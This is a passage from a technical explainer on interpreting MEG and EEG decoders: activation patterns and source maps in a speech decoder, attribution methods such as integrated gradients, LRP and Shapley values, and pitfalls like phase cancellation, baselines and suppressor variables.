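where λ sets the balance between the two goals. The solution is j = Gᵀ(GGᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹a. Suppose that two neighbouring sources affect a single sensor equally, so G = (1, 1), and the sensor measures 1. The currents (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit. When λ is close to zero, the method chooses (0.5, 0.5), because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1². If only the first source was active, half of the estimated current is in the wrong place. This preference for spreading activity out is why minimum-norm maps are smooth and mix the signals of different regions, a drawback noted in *Improving the Nulling Beamformer Using Subspace Suppression*. A patch of colour on such a map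 may be much larger than the source behind it.

### Twenty-five branches for speech

The most ambitious use of the two rules so far is in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues, 2026), which applies them to a decoder of heard speech. The data are MEG recordings of 27 people listening to four short stories. Given three seconds of MEG, the network has to pick the matching three seconds of audio from 1,005 candidates. The pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0 converts each audio segment into a sequence of vectors, and the network learns to produce a similar sequence from the matching MEG. It then picks the candidate whose sequence is most similar to its own.

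The network identified 39.75% of segments correctly, averaged over six training runs, whereas guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The correct segment was among its ten best candidates in 70.4% of cases. The decoder has about 487,000 parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as the decoder by Défossez and colleagues on which it is based. The earlier decoder reached 41.3% among 1,363 candidates, but its test segments were aligned with the beginnings of words, so we can't rank the two decoders by these figures.

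Its first layers combine the 208 sensors into 25 branches. This step uses several matrices, but with nothing nonlinear between them, they multiply into a single matrix of 25 spatial filters. Each listener has a separate set of these filters because heads and brains differ. Each branch also has a temporal filter of 15 weights, which covers 150 milliseconds and is the same for all listeners. Before training, Semenkov and colleagues removed eye and heart signals, which can also follow the course of a story.

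Semenkov and colleagues chose the number of branches by experiment. As they added branches, accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off between 10 and 25. In one series of training runs, accuracy was 39.5% with 15 branches and 40.0% with 25. The model closest to the original design, with 270 branches and a deeper network behind them, reached only 36.4%. They infer that the useful information lies in a small subspace, meaning that a few combinations of sensors are enough to capture it.

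To locate the sources, they computed 25 spatial patterns for each of the 27 listeners, 675 in all, and projected them onto the cortex with the minimum-norm method. They discarded seven patterns as too irregular and grouped the rest into 49 clusters by the similarity of their source maps and frequency spectra. The twelve largest clusters fall into three groups. The most prominent group lies in both hemispheres along the superior temporal gyrus, which contains areas that process sound. Another extends back and up from there, towards regions that many accounts associate with speech sounds and articulation. The third includes the left inferior frontal cortex and parts of the temporal lobe further forward. A neuroscientist would expect to find these regions in a study of speech.

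The spectra differed between the hemispheres. Clusters on the right had a single peak at about 6.7 Hz. Clusters on the left also had a dominant slow peak, and a weaker second component at 13.3 Hz. Semenkov and colleagues relate this difference to the neuroscientist David Poeppel's theory that the left auditory cortex analyses sound in shorter time windows than the right and so favours rapid changes.

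The measurement is too coarse to support much of this yet. A pattern of 15 values, sampled 100 times per second, can only distinguish frequencies about 100/15 ≈ 6.7 Hz apart, so its spectrum has values only at 0, 6.7, 13.3, 20 Hz and so on. The component at 13.3 Hz could come from a rhythm at 11 Hz or at 16 Hz, which electrophysiologists would assign to different bands. The shared slow peak also tells us little, because slow activity dominates most brain recordings and would appear in the pattern even if the temporal filter did not select it. The left-right difference is more interesting, but Semenkov and colleagues found it by inspecting the clusters and have not yet tested whether it holds across listeners. A version of the model with longer filters, of 49 weights, would resolve frequencies about 2 Hz apart, and it was slightly more accurate than the main model.

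### Is a branch a source?

Semenkov and colleagues expect each branch to become tuned to a particular neuronal source. Their main evidence is that the maps agree with the known anatomy of speech perception. Zubarev and colleagues had similar evidence for LF-CNN. In one representative participant, the most informative pattern for each stimulus resembled the averaged brain response to that stimulus in location and side. But they cautioned that it was unclear how well such patterns match neural activity, and that this needed systematic testing.

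Agreement with known anatomy is encouraging, but it is a weak test for speech. Sound activates the auditory cortex strongly, so many different combinations of the sensors would produce a map that peaks there. There are also mathematical reasons to doubt the stronger claim that individual branches correspond to individual sources.

#### Branches that can trade places with mixtures

Suppose that two branches have the same temporal filter. One extracts the signal v_L from the left auditory cortex and the other extracts v_R from the right. The next layer computes the weighted sum c₁v_L + c₂v_R. A second network could instead have the branches

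v₁ = v_L + v_R,  v₂ = v_L − v_R,

followed by a layer with the weights (c₁ + c₂)/2 and (c₁ − c₂)/2. Inserting them gives

(c₁ + c₂)/2 · (v_L + v_R) + (c₁ − c₂)/2 · (v_L − v_R) = c₁v_L + c₂v_R.

The two networks produce the same output for every possible recording, so no measure of accuracy can distinguish them. Yet the first appears to have recovered one source in each hemisphere, while both branches of the second have patterns that cover both hemispheres.

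The argument extends to any number of branches with a common temporal filter. If **v** = Wᵀu contains their outputs and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix C, then for every invertible matrix Q

C **v** = (C Q⁻¹)(Q **v**).

The mixtures Q**v** are also valid branches, since each is a spatial filter followed by the same temporal filter. Their patterns are the columns of Cov(u) W Qᵀ, which are mixtures of the old patterns and span the same subspace. The recording and the task determine at most this subspace, and which patterns within it the branches learn depends on chance during training.

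There are two ways to prevent such mixing. One is to give the branches different temporal filters. A single spatial filter and a single temporal filter generally cannot produce the sum of a 10 Hz signal from one place and a 20 Hz signal from another, so that sum cannot replace a branch. The other is to add a nonlinear step directly after each branch. LF-CNN sets the negative values of each branch's output to zero before later layers combine the branches, and the network of Petrosyan and colleagues measures the strength of each rhythm separately. In both cases, mixing two branches would usually change the final output. Only the scale of a branch, and in some designs its sign, remains arbitrary.

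The speech decoder has the first safeguard but not the second. No nonlinear step follows its temporal filters, and the next layer combines all 25 branches. Branches can therefore be mixed exactly only if their temporal filters are equal up to a constant factor. But filters with only 15 weights may well be similar, and mixing two branches with similar filters changes the output very little. When Semenkov and colleagues replaced all temporal filters with a scaling factor, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. In that reduced network, every branch has the same temporal filter, so the branches can be mixed freely. The task therefore only weakly constrains which set of branches the full network learns.

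This affects the left-right difference in frequency, because that result depends on assigning each branch and its spectrum to a hemisphere. Agreement between listeners does not remove the doubt, because all listeners share the temporal filters and the later layers, so a mixture that suits one listener appears in all the others. The shared filters also make a branch's spectra more alike across listeners than if the network had learned separate filters for each listener.

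Semenkov and colleagues also report an analysis that is less exposed to this problem. They reduced all patterns to a ten-dimensional subspace and searched it for point-like sources with a variant of RAP-MUSIC. This method compares the subspace with the pattern that a current at each cortical location would produce, accepts the best location if the match exceeds a threshold, removes its contribution and searches again. In the two-hemisphere example, v_L + v_R and v_L − v_R span the same subspace as v_L and v_R, so the method could recover the left and right sources from either network. Semenkov and colleagues found sources in both auditory cortices, the medial temporal lobe and the frontal lobe. However, the method assumes that the sources are small enough to count as points.

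#### Sources that are active together

The rule for a single branch leaves out the factor Cov(ŝ)⁻¹, which is harmless only if the sources are uncorrelated. Otherwise, even a branch that isolates one source perfectly can have a pattern that includes others.

In the auditory system they are not. Sounds evoke symmetrical responses that are locked to the stimulus in both hemispheres, which Gascoyne, Furlong and colleagues (2016), in *Localising the auditory N1m with event-related beamformers*, describe as a difficult case for locating sources with MEG. Suppose that the left and right sources have the patterns g_L and g_R, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.6 after temporal filtering. A branch that extracts only the left source then has the pattern

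Cov(u) w = g_L + 0.6 g_R.

The source map shows activity on the right at 60% of its strength on the left, although the branch receives nothing from the right source. If a second branch extracts the right source and has the same temporal filter, the full formula corrects the error. With Cov(ŝ) = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1], the first corrected pattern is

[(g_L + 0.6 g_R) − 0.6 (0.6 g_L + g_R)] / 0.64 = g_L.

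Zubarev and colleagues considered this correction for LF-CNN but left it out because they doubted that filters trained to extract only the informative part of a signal could give an undistorted estimate of how the sources correlate. Their doubt is reasonable, since inverting Cov(ŝ) can amplify its errors. But without the correction, one has to assume the sources are independent. For the speech decoder, this probably makes sources on one side of the brain appear on both. The two-sided clusters are therefore hard to interpret, while those confined to one hemisphere are less affected.

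Later layers can also cancel noise. If one branch extracts s + d and another extracts only the disturbance d, the next layer can subtract the second from the first. The second branch's pattern then correctly locates d, a source unrelated to speech. Converting weights into patterns deals with noise that cancels within a branch, but it doesn't show which branches serve to cancel noise in others. Zubarev and colleagues suspected that some components of LF-CNN had this function, because those components contributed little to any class.

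The number of branches is a poor count of sources. Petrosyan and colleagues proposed estimating the number of sources by the smallest number of branches at which accuracy stops rising. For speech, accuracy stops rising at about 10 branches, so by this criterion up to 15 of the 25 branches may be redundant. But two sources that always rise and fall together need only one branch, and a wave of activity that travels across the cortex may need several.

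#### One template and one training run

The forward model has to describe the listener's head. Semenkov and colleagues had usable brain scans for only six people, because the software that removed faces from the public scans to protect privacy had cut off too much. They therefore used one template brain for all 27 listeners, in the same position relative to the sensors.

This can shift sources by more than the distance between neighbouring areas. Jaiswal, Nenonen and Parkkonen (2025), in *Pseudo‐MRI Engine for MRI‐Free Electromagnetic Source Imaging*, cite an earlier study in which warping a template to fit each person's head reduced EEG source localisation error by 14 mm on average. The figure may not apply to MEG, but the inferior frontal cortex and the superior temporal gyrus lie on opposite sides of a single deep fold, so even a smaller error could move a source from one to the other.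 The effect of using a template also depends on the method. *Consistency of magnetoencephalographic functional connectivity and network reconstruction* found a template adequate for studying connections between regions with a different technique, but warned that minimum-norm methods are likely to perform worse when they rely on the exact shape of the cortex.

A shared template also makes agreement between listeners less meaningful. Because the same matrix converts every listener's sensor patterns into source maps, two listeners with similar sensor patterns get similar maps even if their sources are in different places. With individual scans, the differences between people would be useful, because a location that fits many differently folded brains is more credible than one that fits a single brain. Semenkov and colleagues acknowledge the template's limits and decline to assign individual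 clusters to named areas. They plan to compare the maps with individual anatomy for the six listeners whose scans were usable.

The source maps, clusters and spectra all come from a single training run. Semenkov and colleagues repeated the training five more times with different random starting values, but used these runs only to measure accuracy and to repeat an experiment in which they replaced parts of the recording. Accuracy varied by about a third of a percentage point between runs. This is weak evidence that the maps are stable, because networks that predict equally well can have different branches. The branches of the six networks could be compared directly without new recordings or training. If the branches correspond to sources, each should reappear in all six networks, though its order, scale and sign may differ. The individual patterns will instead differ between runs if only the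 subspace is stable, but the six subspaces will be nearly the same.

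## What an attribution map computes

Activation patterns describe linear layers, but a foundation model has many nonlinear layers. Attribution methods therefore treat the network as a whole. They take one recording and one output of the network and score each part of the recording, usually each channel at each time point. The score is meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output.

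But "contributed" can mean several things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method depends on assumptions, such as what a missing input would look like. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between different methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5.

In the formulas below, f(x) is the output to explain, usually the network's score for a class before it converts the scores into probabilities. The symbol xᵢ stands for one input value, such as the voltage at one electrode at one time point.

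### Small changes

The simplest method, saliency, computes the gradient

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

which gives the rate at which the output would change if xᵢ changed slightly. This can be very different from the effect of a large change. The function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a slightly different input would leave the output at 1. Yet the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to show that a gradient can miss an input on which the output depends.

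Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the measured value:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

For a linear decoder f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient times the input is wᵢxᵢ, the amount each input adds to the output. For a nonlinear network, it is the amount each input would add if the slope at the recording applied everywhere. In the example, the slope is 0, so this score is also 0.

### Comparison with a baseline

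Integrated gradients starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of a signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the recording and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With the baseline 0 and the input 2, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient of the saturating function is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network approximate the integral well enough in practice.

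*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also compares the recording with a baseline but needs only one backward pass through the network. In its basic version, it divides the change in each unit's output by the change in the unit's input. In the example, the unit max(0, z) receives z = 1 − x. Between baseline and recording, z falls from 1 to −1 and the unit's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula for f cancel, so the score is the change in x times this ratio, which is again 2 · 0.5 = 1. DeepLIFT's scores also satisfy completeness, as *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) notes.

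Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For example, max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂²) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂²) are equal for all inputs. At x = (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives the scores (1.5, −0.5) for the first formula and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives about (1.85, −0.85) for both, because it uses only gradients of the function itself. This difference matters when comparing training runs, which can learn the same function in different ways.

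### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on back to the recording. If unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ and has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives input i the relevance

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ.

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, so z = 2. If the unit has relevance 1, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what ε and the constants bⱼ absorb.

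For the saturating function at x = 2, this rule gives a score of 0. The unit max(0, 1 − x) outputs 0 there, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1. The basic rule therefore doesn't solve the problem of flat regions, although Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that do. In ReLU networks without constants, the rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, apart from the effect of ε.

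Attention layers need additional rules because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the recording. An attention layer replaces each patch with a weighted sum of values from all patches, and it computes the weights from the patches too. For a product a · v, gradient times input assigns av to each factor, so the total is twice the output. AttnLRP, the extension of LRP to attention, assigns half of av to each factor instead. It uses a linear approximation for the softmax function, which turns raw attention scores into weights.

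These rules do not work for every model. The first layers of the EEG foundation model NeuroRVQ produce values of around 0.01, and Širca and colleagues found that dividing by such small numbers inflated the relevance about a hundredfold in each of 12 blocks. They used gradient times input instead for NeuroRVQ and another model. On four models where LRP was stable, LRP and gradient times input highlighted similar regions.

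Different studies also use the name LRP for different combinations of rules. For LaBraM's first layer, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used a rule that distributes relevance according to the squared weights and ignores the measured voltages. Maps from this rule are not directly comparable with maps from the basic rule, which multiplies by the voltage.

### Removing parts of the recording

Occlusion replaces part of the recording and measures the change in the output:

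f(x) − f(x with part i replaced).

Occlusion scores an input by how much the output changes when that input is set to zero. It needs no access to the inside of the network, but it can miss inputs that duplicate each other. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), setting either input to zero at (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of 0, although setting both to zero would reduce the output to 0. This is a realistic concern for EEG because neighbouring electrodes often record nearly the same signal.

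Shapley values solve this by adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order. The score of a part is the average change in the output when it joins the parts already present. For M parts,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all groups of parts that do not include i, |S| is the number of parts in a group, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. In the example, whichever input comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½.

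Four seconds of EEG from 64 electrodes, sampled 200 times per second, contain 51,200 values, which can form 2⁵¹²⁰⁰ different groups. In practice, researchers combine the values into larger parts and estimate the scores from a sample of groups, for example with KernelSHAP.

Someone also has to define v(S), because a network usually can't run with inputs missing. Suppose that two electrodes always record the same signal, with mean 0 and a current value of 1, and that the network uses only the first, so f(x) = x₁. If we fill in missing values with the mean, the scores are (1, 0). If we fill them in with what the other electrode predicts, the second electrode alone gives an output of 1, and the scores become (½, ½). The scores (1, 0) describe what the network uses, while (½, ½) also reflects which channels are related in the recording.

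The table compares the methods on the two functions, with a baseline of zero and min(1, x₁ + x₂) written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

| Method | Question | Saturating function at x = 2 | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change with this input? | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | What would the input add if the slope were the same everywhere? | 0 | 0, 0 |
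| Integrated gradients | What does the input add on a straight path from the baseline? | 1 | ½, ½ |
| DeepLIFT | What does the input add if each unit's total change counts as one step? | 1 | ½, ½ |
| LRP, basic rule | What share of the output do the active units pass back to the input? | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | What changes if only this input is replaced? | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | What does the input add on average, over all orders? | 1 | ½, ½ |

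Grad-CAM does not fit into this table because it scores positions in a late layer rather than inputs. Such a layer contains several feature maps Aᵏ, each with a value at every position p. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions of a map to get a weight αₖ, and then computes

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(p)).

The Grad-CAM map shows roughly where the layer holds evidence for a class, but it omits evidence against the class because negative values are set to zero. In many EEG networks, an early spatial filter merges all the electrodes, so positions in later layers correspond only to points in time, and Grad-CAM cannot produce a scalp map from those layers.

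### Oscillations change the sign of the gradient

Most attribution methods come from image recognition, where a pixel has a similar meaning from one image to the next. An EEG voltage at a given moment may be positive in one trial and negative in the next, even if a brain rhythm is equally strong in both.

A decoder that measures the power of a rhythm is insensitive to such changes of phase, but its gradient is not. With spatial weights w, the power at one moment is

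f(x) = (w·x)²,  ∂f/∂xᵢ = 2(w·x)wᵢ.

At the peak of a 10 Hz oscillation, w·x might be 1, which makes the gradient 2wᵢ. Half a cycle (50 milliseconds) later, w·x is −1 and the gradient is −2wᵢ. When people imagine movements, the phase usually varies at random from trial to trial. The average gradient across trials is then close to zero at every electrode and time point, even though the decoder uses only this rhythm.

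Multiplying by the input prevents this, because the voltage changes sign together with the gradient. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives

IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ 2α(w·x)wᵢ dα = wᵢxᵢ(w·x),

and these scores add up to (w·x)². If the signals have mean zero, their average over many trials is

wᵢ · Cov(xᵢ, w·x) = wᵢaᵢ · Var(w·x),

where aᵢ is the activation pattern. So for a power detector, the averaged map is the filter multiplied by the pattern, channel by channel.

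In the heartbeat example, such an average can hide a channel that the decoder uses. There x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and w = (1, −1). If s = 1 and d = 2, the scores are (3, −2). If s = 1 and d = −2, they are (−1, 2). Their average is (1, 0), so the second channel has a score of zero on the map even though the decoder uses it in both trials.

Averaging the absolute values of the gradients would also avoid the cancellation. Like absolute activation patterns, such a map needs a noise baseline, such as the map of a network that is untrained or was trained on shuffled labels.

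### A flat line as the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image in object recognition. For EEG, the usual baseline is zero, which is roughly the average voltage of each channel after preprocessing. However, a living brain does not produce a flat line, so a channel that stays at zero for seconds looks more like a disconnected electrode.

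A flat line is also the wrong comparison when the evidence is a weaker rhythm. In the earlier example, imagining a right-hand movement halves the power over the left motor cortex from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the right side at 1. If a decoder computes the difference f = P_right − P_left, then f rises from 0 to 0.5. Measured from a flat line, the right side contributes +1 and the left side −0.5. Measured from rest, the right side contributes 0 and the left side +0.5. The flat line therefore gives the largest score to the side where nothing changed, and the side where the rhythm weakened appears to be evidence against the movement. If the network takes the logarithm of the power, as the small network of Schirrmeister and colleagues does, the value for a flat line is minus infinity, so the software must set a lower limit, and the scores depend on that limit.

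Occlusion has a similar problem, because the network may react to the zeros themselves. When Širca and colleagues set a random half of the channels to zero, the accuracy of the foundation model BrainOmni fell by 12.8 percentage points on average. When they removed the channels from the input instead, it fell by only 2.4 points.

One alternative is to use many real recordings as baselines and average the scores. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that Gradient-SHAP does this for integrated gradients and DeepSHAP does it for DeepLIFT. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the average output for the baselines, a result that *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives for integrated gradients. With resting trials as baselines, the map describes what distinguishes a trial from rest, which is usually closer to what a neuroscientist wants to know. The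 path between two real recordings can still be unrealistic. If their rhythms have opposite phases, the signal halfway between them is again a flat line.

### From time points to frequencies

Neuroscientists usually describe EEG in terms of frequency bands, but the methods so far score time points. An obvious idea is to compute the spectrum of the attribution map, which can give the wrong frequency. For the power detector, the score at time t is proportional to the product of two signals that both oscillate at 10 Hz, and

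cos²(2π · 10t) = ½ + ½ cos(2π · 20t).

The spectrum of this map has peaks at 0 and 20 Hz but not at 10 Hz. A reader would conclude that an alpha detector uses the beta band.

It is better to split the recording than the map. Let xᵢ,b(t) be the part of channel i in band b, so that the bands add up to xᵢ(t). With a zero baseline, the score of the band is

Σ_t xᵢ,b(t) · ḡᵢ(t),

where ḡᵢ(t) is the gradient averaged along the path of integrated gradients. For the 10 Hz detector, ḡᵢ also oscillates at 10 Hz. Over whole cycles its product with a 20 Hz component sums to zero, so the 20 Hz component gets no score. The band scores add up to the channel's total, but they no longer tell us when the rhythm mattered.

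Schirrmeister and colleagues used a different method, one of the earliest for deep EEG networks. They split each trial into frequencies with a Fourier transform, added random noise to the amplitudes, left the phases unchanged and converted the result back into a signal. After 400 perturbations, they correlated the change in each amplitude with the change in the network's output. The effects don't cancel across phases, because a stronger rhythm raises the output of a power detector at any phase. The maps showed, for example, that weaker alpha over the left motor cortex raised the score for the right hand. The perturbations were small enough that the network kept more than 99.5% of its original accuracy, so the method essentially measures a gradient with respect to amplitude and, like ordinary gradients, can miss saturated effects.

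*Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* (Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball, 2017) applied such perturbations to the inner layers of networks trained on data from 14 people, and also shifted the phases. Early layers responded strongly to phase and later layers to amplitude. The response to phase disappeared for high gamma in the second of the four layers examined, for beta in the third and for alpha in the fourth, although in four people the response to alpha phase was already gone in the third. The network thus turns waveforms into power step by step. Gradients at a late layer should be less affected by changing phases, but by that layer the network has combined the signals from different electrodes.

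Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, combine integrated gradients with a filter. To score a band in one channel, they remove the band from that channel and use the result as the baseline. They then sum the scores over time. By completeness, this sum must equal

f(recording) − f(recording without the band in that channel).

The total is therefore the same as occlusion of the band, which takes only two evaluations of the network.

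Removing a band from one channel at a time can give misleading scores when channels share a rhythm. Suppose a decoder computes (x₁ − x₂)² and the same alpha rhythm reaches both channels. The subtraction cancels the rhythm, so it doesn't affect the output. Removing it from either channel alone leaves it uncancelled in the other, and the output rises. Alpha therefore gets a negative score in both channels, although removing it from both at once would not change the output.

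### What gets lost in averaging

A map with tens of thousands of scores per trial is hard to read, so researchers summarise it. Ma and Wang arrange the scores in a table A with one row per channel c and one column per time segment p, and add them up in two ways:

s_c = Σ_p A_cp,  t_p = Σ_c A_cp.

The channel scores s_c make a scalp map, and the segment scores t_p make a time course. Both can hide effects that cancel. If the decoder compares the two hemispheres, the left and right channels may have scores of +1 and −1 at the decisive moment, so the time course is zero there. Ma and Wang also add up the scores when they combine channels into brain regions, which favours regions with more electrodes. *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2022) uses means instead, which removes this advantage but dilutes a strong effect at a single electrode.

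The map also depends on whether a study takes absolute values before or after averaging. Širca and colleagues take absolute values first and then average over time and trials. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues first average the signed scores of each trained network, then judge the resulting map by its absolute size. If an electrode scores +3 in one trial and −3 in the next, the first procedure gives 3 and the second gives 0. Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, and the scores no longer add up to the output.

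The signs in an averaged map can reverse when a model is retrained. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM several times on each task and obtained maps that looked almost identical except for reversed signs. They do not explain why, but the reason may be that LRP scores approximately sum to the output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. If one network leans slightly towards the first class and another towards the second, the sums of their averaged maps have opposite signs.

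They also measured how much a shared map loses compared with the maps of single trials. In their best network for left and right fist movements, they replaced ten channels one after another, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how far the output moved towards the opposite decision. The output moved by 0.80 on average when the order came from each trial's own LRP map, by 0.39 when the averaged map gave one order for all 596 test trials, and by 0.05 when the order was random. The averaged map therefore contains useful information, but about half of the effect depended on details that differed between trials. This result comes from a single network, but Apicella and colleagues also found that the relevant features varied considerably from one sample to another, although many recurred across recording sessions.

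A map averaged over participants may not describe any one of them. If a network relies on the eyes in half the participants and on the motor cortex in the other half, the group map shows both at medium strength, as it would if the network used both in everyone. Some maps also leave out many trials. Širca and colleagues include only correct predictions in the most confident quarter, and Ma and Wang include only correct predictions with a probability of at least 0.7. These maps show what the network uses when it predicts correctly, so they cannot explain its errors.

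### From two layers to foundation models

According to Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, Sturm and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to EEG, in 2016, using a simple two-layer network. They summarised the scores as scalp maps and time courses, a format the LaBraM study still uses. Lawhern and colleagues later used DeepLIFT to examine which parts of single trials their network, EEGNet, relied on. Sturm's and Lawhern's groups each applied one main attribution method to one kind of network.

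EEG-Xplain, which Ma and Wang released in September 2026, applies six methods to five foundation models. The methods are integrated gradients, Gradient-SHAP, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of a recording. Because the models divide recordings differently, the tool converts all scores into a common table of channels and time segments. This makes the methods comparable but limits detail. In one experiment, the table had only five time segments for three of the models, and 15 for the model that divides recordings most finely.

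How well the methods agree depends on the model. For CBraMod on the abnormal clinical EEG task, integrated gradients, Gradient-SHAP, LIME and occlusion all selected the same five most important channels, and KernelSHAP selected four of them. For LaBraM on the same task, each method's channel ranking had an average correlation of only 0.17 to 0.31 with the other methods' rankings. Grad-CAM often disagreed with the rest. Ma and Wang attribute this to its origin in image networks, whose feature maps correspond more clearly to positions in the input. The figures for this dataset may not generalise, since the results table names only one person for each class.

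Ma and Wang also compared each method's channel scores with the drop in the model's output after they replaced one channel at a time with its mean. Occlusion is nearly the same calculation, so its scores should match these drops closely. For recordings labelled normal, occlusion's correlation with them was 0.99 for EEGMamba but −0.41 for BIOT. Ma and Wang do not explain the negative value, but it may come partly from differences in how the two calculations replace a channel.

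In another experiment, the models distinguished 34 people with depression from 30 healthy people. For CBraMod, most methods highlighted the back of the head in healthy people and frontal and central channels in patients. Ma and Wang consider this consistent with earlier findings but warn that the widespread gamma scores probably partly reflect muscle activity. The tool then passes the scores to a large language model, which writes a report for clinicians. Such a model, trained on the medical literature, can supply a physiological explanation for many different maps, so a convincing report is no additional evidence that the network uses the process described.

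## Inputs that help without carrying the signal

An attribution map can give a high score to a channel that contains no information about the target. The heartbeat channel in the earlier examples was useless on its own, but the decoder needed it to remove noise from another channel. Such a channel is a suppressor variable, an input that is statistically independent of the target but improves the prediction when a decoder combines it with other inputs.

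A small example shows how this works. Let the signal s and the disturbance d each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The recording contains x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the task is to determine s. Someone who sees only x₂ has to guess and is right half the time. Someone who sees only x₁ knows s when x₁ is 2 or −2 but has to guess when it is 0, and so is right 75% of the time. Someone who sees both channels can compute x₁ − x₂, which always equals s, even when x₁ is 0.

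The channel x₂ is therefore informative about s only when x₁ is also known. This is because x₁ is a collider, a variable with two independent causes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, regardless of what they eat. Among patients with a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, but below 0.1% after one with 100 grams, because the large breakfast already explains the reading. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative Shapley value, which a careless reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

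A confound, by contrast, is related to the target even on its own, often because something else influences both. The marker on the screen did this in the earlier experiment.

| Input | Related to the target on its own? | Can it improve prediction in combination? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant input | no | no | noise that no other channel shares |
| Suppressor | no | yes | heartbeat that also reaches an informative channel |
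| Confound | yes | yes | eyes turning to the marker |

Confounds and suppressors have different consequences when conditions change. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat (0.5 for guessing). Networks trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats reached 0.92 on similar photographs, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class reached about 0.89 on both tests. The attribution maps, however, hardly differed between the two kinds of training. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3% of the variation in its relative importance.

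### How attribution methods score a suppressor

In the earlier example, f(x) = x₁ − x₂, setting s = 1 and d = 2 gives inputs of 3 and 2 and an output of 1. Gradient times input gives the scores (3, −2), so the channel without any signal gets a score twice as large in magnitude as the output.

Using another method would not help, because integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, the basic rule of LRP, occlusion and Shapley values all give (3, −2) for this function when the baseline is zero. The methods agree here because they all multiply each weight by its input, so their agreement doesn't show that the map is reliable, though researchers sometimes take agreement as a sign that it is.

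The scores correctly describe how the inputs add up to the output. The score of 3 for x₁ consists of 1 from the signal and 2 from the disturbance, and the −2 for x₂ cancels the disturbance. With d = 20, the scores would be 21 and −20 and the output would be the same, so the size of the scores mostly reflects the strength of the disturbance in that trial.

Shapley values behave somewhat better if they are computed by filling in a missing channel with what the other channel predicts. If s and d are normally distributed with variances 1 and 4, the expected output is 3/5 = 0.6 given only x₁ = 3, and 0 given only x₂. Averaging over the two orders in which the channels can be added gives scores of (0.8, 0.2). The suppressor's score is smaller in magnitude and has changed sign, but it is not zero.

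Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived such scores for a whole family of problems. The target y is +1 or −1, and the channels are x₁ = y + η₁ and x₂ = η₂. The two noise terms have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation c. The best classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂.

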